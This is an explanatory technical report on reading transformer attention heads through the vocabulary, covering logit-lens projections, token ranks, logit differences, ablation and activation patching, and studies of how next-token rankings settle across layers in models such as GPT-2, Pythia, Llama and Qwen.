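# Reading attention heads through the vocabulary: what logit-lens projections, token ranks and interventions show about next-token prediction

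## How an attention head's output becomes a ranked list of words

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 48 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability use a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. To study a head, they either translate its output into vocabulary words, with a score for each, or turn the head off (or change what it receives) and see how the prediction changes.

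Both rest on the same arithmetic, which can be shown with the prompt "The capital of France is". Any decent model ranks "Paris" near the top, but "the" is also a strong candidate, because the sentence could continue "the largest city in the country". The scores given for this prompt are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

### From text to scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the prompt uses five. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. The residual stream at that token's position starts as this vector.

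Every layer then adds to the stream twice. Its attention heads use the streams at this position and earlier ones to add a vector at this position. Its feed-forward block, often called an MLP, uses only the stream at this position and adds another vector. Because a layer can only add to the stream, whatever a component puts there stays unless a later one adds something that cancels it, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out.

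After the last layer the model takes the stream at the final position, here "is", normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix holds one column for each vocabulary token, and each column is as long as the stream. The score for "Paris" is the dot product of the stream with the "Paris" column: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. This score is the logit, written $z$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

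$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Only the gaps between logits count here. Add 5 to all 50,257 of them and no probability changes.

### What a head reads and what it writes

A head's work falls into two halves. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares "is" with every position so far and produces attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one: perhaps 0.7 on "France", 0.2 on "capital" and the rest scattered. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") is a fixed matrix that turns the stream at an attended position into a vector to add at "is". The head's write is the weighted sum of those vectors:

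$$a_h = \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\; x_j W_{OV}^{h}$$

Here $x_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer, and $\alpha_{h,j}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to it.

Textbooks usually describe joining the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results. The heads in a layer therefore work in parallel, and none receives the others' output. The same paper describes a thought experiment that involves running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the paper's small attention-only models, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

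Projecting a head's output onto the vocabulary shows only what its OV circuit does. Explaining why the head attended to "France" requires examining the QK circuit and often the earlier heads whose outputs it uses.

### The logits as a sum of writes

Since components only add, the final stream at "is" equals the opening vector plus every head's write and every feed-forward write. If the unembedding came next, it could be applied to each term separately and the results added. But the final normalisation comes first. In GPT-2, it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread $s$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Only the division prevents the terms from being handled separately, because $s$ depends on the whole vector.

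The usual remedy, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, is to treat the spread as a constant. Take the value of $s$ from the run under study and hold it there. The logit of any token $w$ then becomes

$$z_w = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{c} c\cdot \tilde u_w + b_w$$

where $c$ runs over the opening vector and all the writes, $\tilde u_w$ is the token's unembedding column with the gain and the mean subtraction folded into it, and $b_w$ is a constant that depends on no component. Pick out the term that belongs to one head and the result is the head projection:

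$$\Delta z_w^{h} = \frac{a_h\cdot \tilde u_w}{s}$$

If a head's output has a dot product of 12 with the "Paris" column and the final spread is 20, the head contributes 12/20 = 0.6 to the logit of "Paris". Computing this contribution for every token in the vocabulary and sorting the results gives the ranked list, with the tokens the head pushes up at the top and those it pushes down at the bottom. Most papers call this contribution direct logit attribution.

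For a completed run, the terms sum exactly to the logit. Holding $s$ fixed becomes an approximation only when someone removes a head, because that also changes the spread.

Many papers leave out the normalisation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does so in its derivation, and Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, argued that normalisation changes the size of an update but not its direction. This holds for the division, which shrinks every entry in a head's list by the same factor and so preserves the order, but the gain stretches some coordinates more than others and can reorder the words. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) is stricter and folds the gain into the matrix. It also removes two components that cannot affect the prediction: the direction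 that mean subtraction deletes, which is why the matrix for the model Pythia-1B has 2,047 columns, and any amount that all tokens' logits share. A head that adds 0.6 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.6 to every other logit does not change the prediction, so a raw score means little until one subtracts the average over the vocabulary.

The bottom of the list deserves as much attention as the top. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied the projection to a model that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. Some of the model's heads each covered a particular group of columns or rows. When a digit was already in a column, the head covering that column lowered the digit's logit for every cell in it. Listing only the head's top words would have hidden this suppression, which is its main effect.

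### The logit lens, and where these readings came from

The older reading works on the whole stream. Take its state after layer $l$, pretend the model ends there, and apply the final normalisation and the unembedding:

$$z_w^{(l)} = \mathrm{LN}(x^{l})\cdot u_w$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation and $u_w$ the token's plain unembedding column. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The post used grids to show GPT-2's top prediction at every second layer for a passage of text. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer gave "oreceptor" before later layers gave "oregressive". The original version normalised the stream but left out the learned gain, so it differed slightly from the formula above. Other researchers have since trained corrections for the lens.

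Decoding intermediate states this way was not guaranteed to work. The post notes that a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate the stream by some arbitrary amount at each layer. It would lose no information, but its intermediate states would decode to gibberish. nostalgebraist's explanation is that residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream unchanged, which tends to keep every layer in the same coordinates. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. This is a reason to expect readable intermediate states in models of this kind, but it doesn't prove that everything in those states is readable, which is why the post calls the lens partial. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that the model uses further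 on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

Elhage and colleagues built on the same linearity a year later. Because the stream is a sum of many writes, they multiplied out each write to see how it connects to the logits, and called the result for a head its "logit effect". Their models had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Dar and colleagues then extended the idea to all the weights of full-sized models, mainly GPT-2 medium, without running the model. They multiplied a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a table with a row and a column for each vocabulary item. Each entry shows how much the head promotes one word when it attends to another. The table describes what a head would tend to write, which can differ from what the head projection shows it wrote on "The capital of France is", because by the time a middle-layer head attends to "France",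 the stream there no longer holds only the word's own embedding.

The change in the lens reading across a layer does not generally equal the sum of that layer's projections, because the lens divides each intermediate state by that state's own spread, whereas the projection divides every write by the final state's spread.

### Splitting a write by source token

A head's write is itself a sum over positions, so the projection splits again. The share of the "Paris" logit that arrives from position $j$ through head $h$ is

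$$\Delta z_{w}^{h,j} = \frac{\alpha_{h,j}\; (x_j W_{OV}^{h})\cdot \tilde u_w}{s}$$

If a head adds 0.6 to the score for "Paris", perhaps 0.55 of that comes from "France", 0.04 from "capital" and 0.01 from the other tokens. The attention weights alone would not reveal this split. A head can attend heavily to a position that adds almost nothing to a word's score, because the vector there is small or does not point toward the word. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses the split to compare how much two groups of input tokens contribute to the next token when instructions in a prompt conflict.

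The 0.55 is the contribution of the position at "France", which can differ from the influence of the word "France". In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) warned against treating the two as the same, because by the middle layers the stream at each position is already a mixture of several input tokens. In their illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the word "time". The earlier word "upon" makes up half of the content at the first position and a quarter at the second, so they credit it with 5 + 1 = 6 logits. In the running example, the stream at "France" may well have absorbed "capital of" from the words before it. The split is exact for positions, but dividing it among words requires an estimate of the mixing.

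### Why logits add and probabilities do not

Suppose four candidate tokens have these logits before three heads add their outputs: "the" 3.0, "London" 2.2, "Rome" 2.1 and "Paris" 2.0. The heads add 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 to the logit of "Paris", raising it by 1.1 to 3.1. For simplicity, the example leaves the other logits unchanged, though real heads would change them at least slightly.

If these four candidates are treated as the whole vocabulary, the probability of "Paris" rises from 16.5 to 37.3 per cent, a gain of 20.8 percentage points. Applying each head separately from the starting state gives gains of 4.6, 10.0 and 2.9 points, which total 17.5. The remaining 3.3 points can't be attributed to any one head. They arise because the exponential makes each further increase in the logit raise the probability by more while the candidate is still well short of certainty. Close to certainty the effect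 reverses, and further increases add almost nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the token started.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, built a detector for false statements in a model's answers. They wanted each head's share of a token's probability, but found that the heads' separate probability changes do not sum to the change made by the whole attention block. They therefore divided the block's change among its heads in proportion to the exponential of each head's logit contribution, which guarantees that the shares add up. This rule distorts the heads' relative contributions. For logit contributions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, it gives shares of about 31, 41 and 28 per cent, whereas dividing in proportion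 to the logits themselves would give 27, 55 and 18. An exponential is also always positive, so when the block raises a token's probability, a head that lowered the token's logit still receives a positive share. This may not matter much for a detector that only needs usable features, but the plain logit contribution is a better account of what a head did.

### Rank and rank displacement

A token's rank is its position when the logits are sorted from highest to lowest. Papers differ in which tokens they rank. *interpreting GPT* ranked the model's final choice among all 50,257 tokens, while *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranked only the four answer options of multiple-choice questions against one another. Some authors count from 0. Ranks in this report are among the full vocabulary and start at 1, unless a source does otherwise.

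Rank displacement is the number of places that the target token moves when a layer or a head adds its write:

$$D = \text{rank before} - \text{rank after}$$

A positive value means the token moved up the ranking. This measure is easier to understand than a change in score, since "this head moved Paris from fourth to second" is clearer than "this head added 0.3".

The four candidates show why a change in rank is a poor measure of a head's contribution. "Paris" starts in fourth place with a score of 2.0. The head that adds 0.3 raises it to 2.3, moving it past "Rome" and "London" into second place. The next head adds 0.6, the largest amount of the three, but "Paris" stays second because its new score of 2.9 is still below the 3.0 for "the". The head that adds only 0.2 then raises it to 3.1 and into first place.

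Change the order in which the heads write and the credit moves:

| Order of writing | Places from the 0.3 head | Places from the 0.6 head | Places from the 0.2 head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In all four orders, the first head to write moves "Paris" up two places, the second leaves its rank unchanged and the third moves it up one. The displacement credited to a head here depends on when it writes, not on the size of its contribution. If the 0.2 head writes first, "Paris" ties with "London" at 2.2, so the count depends on how the software breaks ties. Only the sum of the displacements is the same in every order. It equals the starting rank minus the final rank, which is three places here.

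Layers run one after another, but the heads within a layer write in parallel, so anyone who reports displacement per head has to choose a convention. One convention is to add each head's output alone to the state before the layer. The 0.3 and 0.6 heads then gain two places each and the 0.2 head gains one or two, for a total of five or six, although "Paris" climbed only three. Another is to remove each head's output alone from the state after the layer. "Paris" then falls back to second whichever head is removed, so all three heads look equal. Neither convention is wrong, but a figure for "places gained by head 7" means little unless the convention is stated.

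Ranking a full vocabulary brings two further complications. Tens of thousands of tokens in the middle of the list have similar logits, so a small change in logit can move a word past thousands of others there, whereas near the top a much larger change may move it past only one. A head can also raise the rank of "Paris" without changing its logit, by lowering the logit of "the". Heimersheim and Nanda make a general point about all measures that depend on thresholds. Many components usually contribute and none is decisive, so such a measure may dismiss a large contributor that doesn't cross a threshold, or give all the credit to the one that does. Their example is GPT-2 medium completing a sentence about the city of the Eiffel Tower. The answer's rank jumps around layer 15, when it climbs the last two places, and stays flat through all the other changes in its logit. They still consider such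 measures useful at the end of an investigation, for checking whether the model gets the answer right.

### The difference between two logits

A safer measure in most cases is the logit difference, the target's logit minus that of a chosen rival. "Paris" minus "London" starts at −0.2, and the heads add 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, in any order, to bring it to 0.9. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, because the softmax total cancels when one is divided by the other. "Paris" therefore goes from about 0.8 times as likely as "London" to about 2.5 times. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), where the model had to choose between two names in each test sentence, the average difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

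Subtracting a rival word's logit also removes what contributes equally to both words. A head that promotes city names in general raises "Paris" and "London" by similar amounts, so its effect mostly cancels, which leaves the heads that bear on France. The shared constant that made raw head scores hard to read cancels too. The logit difference can fall as easily as it can rise, whereas a probability already near zero can barely drop. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed that probability can miss heads that work against the right answer, and they recommended the logit difference partly for that reason.

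The logit difference compares only two words, so it can favor the right answer even when the model would predict a third word. After two of the three heads have written, "Paris" leads "London" by 0.7, but the model would still predict "the". The choice of rival also determines which heads look important, so a head that separates capital cities from articles will show up when "Paris" is compared with "the" but not when it is compared with "London". A rise in the difference may also come from a fall in the rival's logit rather than a rise in the answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda note that crude damage to a model tends to flatten its predictions, which raises the difference if the rival was ahead beforehand. They advise looking at the two logits separately as well, and computing several measures. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

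### Muting and patching

A projection shows what a head added, but not whether the prediction depended on it. To find out, researchers mute the head, which means they run the model again with its output replaced, usually by one of three substitutes.

*Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero. It is the simplest kind of ablation to carry out but the hardest to defend, because few heads ever output zero in normal operation, and later layers may have come to depend on some constant part of the output. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, describes zeroing as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the network in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

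A head can also be muted by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what was particular to this prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this slightly more principled than replacing the output with zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. The study of digit grids muted its specialised heads this way. When it muted the head for columns 4 to 6, the logits that head had been holding down rose by about 1.43, while those in a control set fell by 0.17, which agrees with the projection.

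Another option is to replace the head's output on "The capital of France is" with its output on "The capital of Italy is". The prompts share their grammar and the request for a capital, so only the country changes. This may shift the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" twice, because the head stops promoting "Paris" and starts promoting "Rome".

This last kind of muting is a case of activation patching, which means replacing an activation with its value from another run. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes ablation, which removes a component, from patching, which swaps its value, while Heimersheim and Nanda treat zeroing and averaging as kinds of patching. All these methods replace an activation and differ only in where the new value comes from.

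Zhang and Nanda describe the standard method, which takes three runs. Applied to the capital example, the first run stores the model's activations on "The capital of France is". The second records the model's output on "The capital of Italy is". The third repeats the Italian prompt but replaces one head's output with the stored French one. Suppose the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit is 4 in the French run, −4 in the Italian run and −1 in the patched run. The head has then restored 3 of the 8 logits that separate the prompts, which gives a score of 0.375, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

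Patching in this direction tests whether the head is sufficient to bring the answer back. Patching the Italian write into the French run tests whether the head is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give opposite results. If an answer needs two heads together, breaking either one ruins it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one has no effect. The choice of second prompt matters just as much. "The capital of Italy is" finds components that handle the country, while "The currency of France is" would find those that handle the property being requested. Components that respond identically to both prompts do not show up.

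### Direct and total effect

Muting a head at "is" changes the "Paris" logit in two ways. The head's output no longer reaches the unembedding, and every later component that used that output receives a different input, which may change its own output. The direct effect is the logit change from the first of these alone, with the outputs of all later components held at their original values, and the total effect is the change from both together.

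The head projection estimates the direct effect. Zeroing a head with a projection of 0.6 for "Paris" directly lowers that word's logit by 0.6. If the head's output is instead replaced with an average or with output from another prompt, the direct drop is the original output's projection minus the replacement's. The total effect may be quite different. If the "Paris" logit drops by only 0.25, later components have made up 0.35. If it drops by 1.5, some of them depended on the head's output. Researchers separate the direct and indirect routes experimentally with path patching, which Ferrando and colleagues describe in their primer. It sends the altered output to one chosen destination, while everything else receives the original.

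Some heads have no direct effect on the prediction. A head that writes to the residual stream at "France" can affect the prediction at "is" only through a later head that attends to "France", so no projection onto the next-token logits will show its contribution, however much the answer depends on it.

### Context rewinding

The remaining interventions change the text. Researchers shorten the context, or return to an earlier point in it, and check whether a candidate word still ranks highly. These procedures have no standard name, so we call them "context rewinding" here. If the prompt is "Paris is lovely in spring. The capital of France is", deleting the first sentence shows whether "Paris" ranks first because the model can recall the fact or because it can copy the word from the context.

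Methods in this family differ in where they cut the text and what they measure. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) shortens a repetitive context to test whether the target's probability rises. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cuts failed reasoning traces at ten evenly spaced points and samples 16 new continuations from each. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) stops the model after each reasoning step, supplies the opening of an answer and records the candidates' logits. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses a closely related method that replaces a single earlier token with an alternative and compares the distributions of final outcomes.

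In GPT-style models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Cutting words off the end of a text therefore leaves the remaining activations unchanged, and re-running the shortened text is equivalent to restoring the model's stored state at that point. Cutting words from the beginning changes the activations at every position that follows. In both cases the model processes text of a kind it could meet in ordinary use, whereas zeroing a head may produce activations that ordinary text would not. However, removing text is less precise than zeroing a head. If the model stops predicting "Paris" when the opening sentence is removed, hundreds of heads have received different input, and the result alone does not show which of them mattered.

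## When next-token rankings settle across layers

Sorting the logit-lens scores after each layer gives a word's rank at that point in the run. On "The capital of France is", "Paris" might rank 9,000th after layer 3, 40th after layer 20, and first from layer 31 to the output. Layer 31 is then its settling layer, after which its rank no longer changes. These ranks are computed from the whole residual stream, so they don't show the contribution of any single head or block. Researchers have tracked ranks this way in ordinary prose, where almost any token can come next, and in multiple-choice questions, where only a few letters are possible answers.

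### Early candidates in open text

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2026) tracked the top-ranked token across the layers of four models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut English Wikipedia paragraphs short at random word boundaries and read the state at the end of each fragment with the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. They grouped each model's vocabulary by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up roughly a quarter of that text.

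In Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten tokens ranked first after layer 1 in more than 75 per cent of cases, but in only about a third at the output. Tokens outside the thousand most common rose from about 10 per cent of first places in the early layers to roughly 40 per cent at the output. Gupta and colleagues argue that a common token is the best guess in early layers because the model has little information to use. Few attention layers have run, so little of the context has reached the final position, and the middle feed-forward blocks, where earlier work locates much of a model's factual knowledge, have not run yet. The plain logit lens ranks mostly rare tokens first in the same layers, so this result depends on the choice of lens.

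The top-ranked token after the first layer is a poor guide to what the model will output, because it is usually replaced in later layers. When one of the ten most common tokens ranked first after layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, a different token had replaced it by the output about 80 per cent of the time. For top-ranked tokens from outside the most common thousand, the figure was close to 100 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about the overall rate, which it gives as more than 80 per cent in its introduction and 60 to 80 per cent in its results.

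The same study recorded the layer at which the eventual output first reached rank 1. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. When the answer to a prompt such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" had three tokens, the first reached rank 1 around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in the text, as with "York" after "New". Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers.

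Determiners may also reach first place early for a less interesting reason. If "the" tends to lead in the early layers whatever the text, it will have reached first place early whenever it is also the output. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement using the last layer at which the token moved into first place, which is closer to a settling layer, and found similar results. This is some evidence against this explanation, but a default word that context never displaces would also score early on this measure.

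*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied a tuned lens to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The correct next token ranked first at some depth for 47 per cent of them, but at the output for only 39 per cent. So about one in six of the correct tokens that ranked first at some depth no longer did at the output. A study that reports when a word "first appears" at the top will therefore include some words that later layers displace.

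### Whether candidates settle in order

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after the leading candidate settles. They say the $k$-th candidate settles, which they call saturation, at layer $\ell^k$ if the same token holds place $k$ in the ranking from that layer to the output. They claim that the candidates settle in order, so that $\ell^1 < \ell^2 < \ell^3$ and so on. In their GPT-2 XL example, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

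For the main test, they applied the plain logit lens to GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news articles. They kept only the positions where the first candidate had settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers (by layer 40 of 48), so that enough layers remained for the others to settle. This rule would have excluded the "toy" example. At each position they ordered the top five candidates by how early they settled, then averaged each candidate's place in that order across positions. The average place was later for each successive candidate from the first to the fifth, and every increase was statistically significant.

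An average over so many positions can rise steadily even if the order is often wrong at any one of them. A second test therefore scored each position separately. It took every pair of candidates and counted the pair as concordant if the higher-ranked one settled at a strictly earlier layer. All other pairs, including ties, counted as discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the score is a strict version of Kendall's tau:

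$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A score of 1 means that every pair was in the predicted order, and −1 means that none was. GPT-2 XL averaged 0.187, which corresponds to about 59 per cent of pairs in the predicted order and 41 per cent reversed or tied. The score was above zero at 67 per cent of positions. The tendency is real, since none of 1,000 random shufflings of the settling layers produced so high an average, and the test is strict because it counts ties as failures. But the paper's description, "moderate agreement", somewhat overstates the result, which holds over many positions but would not reliably predict the order at any particular position.

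Lioubashevski and colleagues found similar tendencies in an image model and a speech model, and a weaker one in a GPT-2 XL with random, untrained weights, where the average score was 0.082. They take this last result as a sign that the order is built into the transformer architecture. Part of the order may come from sorting alone. A token that takes over first place usually pushes the old leader into second, so second place can hardly ever settle before first. It can settle later, because the tokens in second and third place can swap without affecting the leader. Token scores also tend to lie closer together further down the list, so a small write from a late layer may swap the fourth and fifth candidates even when it cannot change the top token. Neither effect requires training, although the higher average score in the trained model suggests that training adds something.

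The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the model finishes one task, fixing the top token, and then switches to the next. Lioubashevski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the stream how many candidates had settled so far. It was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. To test whether they could trigger the switch, they picked pairs of nearby positions with the same eventual top word but settling layers at least ten apart. In one pair, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but "artist" settled at layer 25 in the first case and layer 40 in the second. They copied the stream from the early-settling position into the following layer at the late-settling one. The word usually settled immediately if the copy came from the early position's settling layer or later, but almost never did if it came from before that layer.

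A switch could produce that step, but the step could also occur without one. The copy replaces the entire stream at that position, and "artist" already ranks first in the stream after "wanted" from layer 25 onwards. If its lead is large enough, the remaining layers will probably keep it first in the new position too. Rank can also jump while the logit grows only gradually. The experiment does establish that the settling layer depends on the state of the stream, not on depth alone.

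The layer at which the second-ranked token settles is also related to how often that token is correct. When GPT-2 XL's top prediction was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32 per cent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17 per cent of the time if it had settled only at the last layer.

### A jump in multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions seem to offer a cleaner case. *The Hard Decision Layer* applied the plain logit lens to four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters: Granite 3.3 2B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used 100 questions, each with four options, from each of four datasets ranging from everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) to graduate-level science (SuperGPQA). After every layer, it ranked the four option letters against one another at the position where the model was about to answer.

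The study follows the letter that the model eventually outputs, whether or not it is correct. Write $\bar r_\ell$ for that letter's average rank after layer $\ell$, over all 100 questions. According to the text, the "hard decision layer" is the one with the largest drop in this average, meaning the largest move towards first place. The printed formula has the opposite sign:

$$\ell_{HDL} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\bar r_\ell - \bar r_{\ell-1}\right]$$

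The bracket is negative when the letter moves up in rank, so the formula as printed would select the layer where the eventual answer falls furthest in rank. Reversing the subtraction gives the average rank displacement, and the reported layers match that version.

The definition places no condition on what happens after the jump. It also yields a layer for any model, because the eventual answer's average rank starts near 2.5, as it would if the four letters were in random order, and ends at exactly 1, so some layer must have the largest drop. The study could discover whether most of the drop happens at a single layer, and whether that layer is the same for different questions.

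For Qwen, both are true. On CommonsenseQA, the eventual answer's average rank goes from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25 of 36, and accuracy jumps from 0.26 to 0.87. Layer 25 is also where the largest drop occurs on the other three datasets. Llama gives a different picture:

| Model and dataset | Layer of largest drop | Average rank just before | Average rank at that layer | Accuracy after the jump | Accuracy at output |
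|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, QASC | 25 | 2.31 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 25 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama, QASC | 18 | 2.35 | 1.42 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 | 2.72 | 1.97 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 | 2.11 | 1.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

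(The paper's captions disagree about whether the accuracies after the jump belong to a single layer or are averages over that layer and all later ones. The ranks belong to single layers.)

The paper says that at this layer the model "commits to its final answer". That description fits Qwen. Even on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen's ranks are least settled, the mean and standard deviation imply that only seven of the 100 eventual answers were not yet ranked first. The description doesn't fit Llama, whose mean rank on the same dataset is 1.97, with a standard deviation of 1.05. Those figures are possible only if another letter still ranked above the eventual answer on between 47 and 61 of the 100 questions, so about half the time Llama goes on to output a different letter from the one ranked first at this layer. Granite, with average ranks of 1.56 to 1.90 after the jump, is closer to Llama than to Qwen,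 and Mistral, at 1.32 to 1.50, falls in between.

A further problem is that Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA falls from 0.41 after the jump to 0.32 at the output. Whichever caption is right, at least nine questions must have changed from a correct letter to a wrong one in the later layers. These were hard questions, and Llama's final accuracy was not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so its preferences may have been weak throughout. Even so, the later layers reversed some of those preferences, so they should not be counted as decisions.

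The claim that the layer is the same for every dataset holds for Qwen and Mistral, but on SuperGPQA the layer shifts from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Mistral had also already reached 0.45 accuracy on CommonsenseQA before the jump, although the paper suggests that accuracy stays at chance until then.

### Four letters and the whole vocabulary

Ranking four letters against one another shows less than ranking them within the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after some middle layer "A" has a logit of 2.1, "B" 1.8, "C" 1.7 and "D" 1.6, while 3,000 other tokens have logits above 2.1. "A" then ranks first among the four letters and 3,001st overall. If the next layer adds 0.4 to "B", it overtakes "A" but is still thousands of places from the top of the vocabulary. If a later layer adds 10 to all four letters, they may rise to the top without changing order. Both kinds of change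 must happen before the model outputs the right letter, and the four-letter ranking can detect only the first.

When all four answer letters rank thousands of places down in the early layers, small differences unrelated to the question can determine their order. Accuracy near 25 per cent in those layers shows that the letters' scores don't yet reflect an answer, though the residual stream could still contain one in another form.

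Gupta and colleagues tracked answer letters against the full vocabulary on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and found that the letters rose to the top ranks before the model settled on one of them. In Pythia-6.9B, all the letters reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers. In the second half, the top-ranked letter changed repeatedly, with some bias towards "A" in the middle. To check this without the lens, they took the residual stream at the answering position from a different task, where the valid answers were "positive" and "negative", and copied it into the same layer during an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer. At a late layer, the copied stream made it answer "positive" or "negative", which showed that the stream by then held the set of possible answers, regardless of which one the model would pick.

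A full-vocabulary ranking treats a lower-case "b" as a rival to "B", although a reader would accept either as the same answer. In Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found lower-case letters near the top of the ranking, along with the word "neutral" in the sentiment task, and their lens-based estimate of when the options had assembled did not match the copying experiment. *The Hard Decision Layer* acknowledges the reverse problem in its own method, which ignores "b", "second" and other forms of an option.

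*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) plots the scores of the four answer letters together with the highest score of any other token. This shows which letter leads and whether it would be the output.

### From an option to its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and which letter stands beside it. Suppose the options are "(A) Rome" and "(B) Paris". The stream could contain "the second option" or "Paris" for several layers before any head turns that into a higher score for "B". The logit lens, applied to the letters, would show nothing until then, followed by a jump in the score for "B". *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) chose the plain logit lens because it measures how close the stream is to a state from which the answer can be read directly.

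Wiegreffe and colleagues found such a delay in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They gave it pairs of prompts with the same question and options, but moved the correct option so that its letter changed. Then they copied the stream at the final position from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. Copying changed the predicted letter at layer 24 but not at earlier layers. In the lens readings, however, the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The information that determined the answer was therefore present before the letter scores reflected it. They traced most of the effect at layer 24 to a single attention head.

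Unusual labels made the delay longer. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although no option in the prompt had those labels. The scores switched abruptly to the right labels at layer 29, and copying the stream from a prompt with the new labels also became decisive at that layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues raise the possibility that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

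Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the choice earlier in the prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the residual stream, on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. At the line break after the last option, before the request for an answer, a probe could identify the winning option from the middle layers. To test whether it was detecting the option or its letter, they shuffled the letters and kept the options in the same order. At the line break, the probe could still identify the winning option's position but not its letter. Close to the point of answering, it could identify the new letter but no longer the position.

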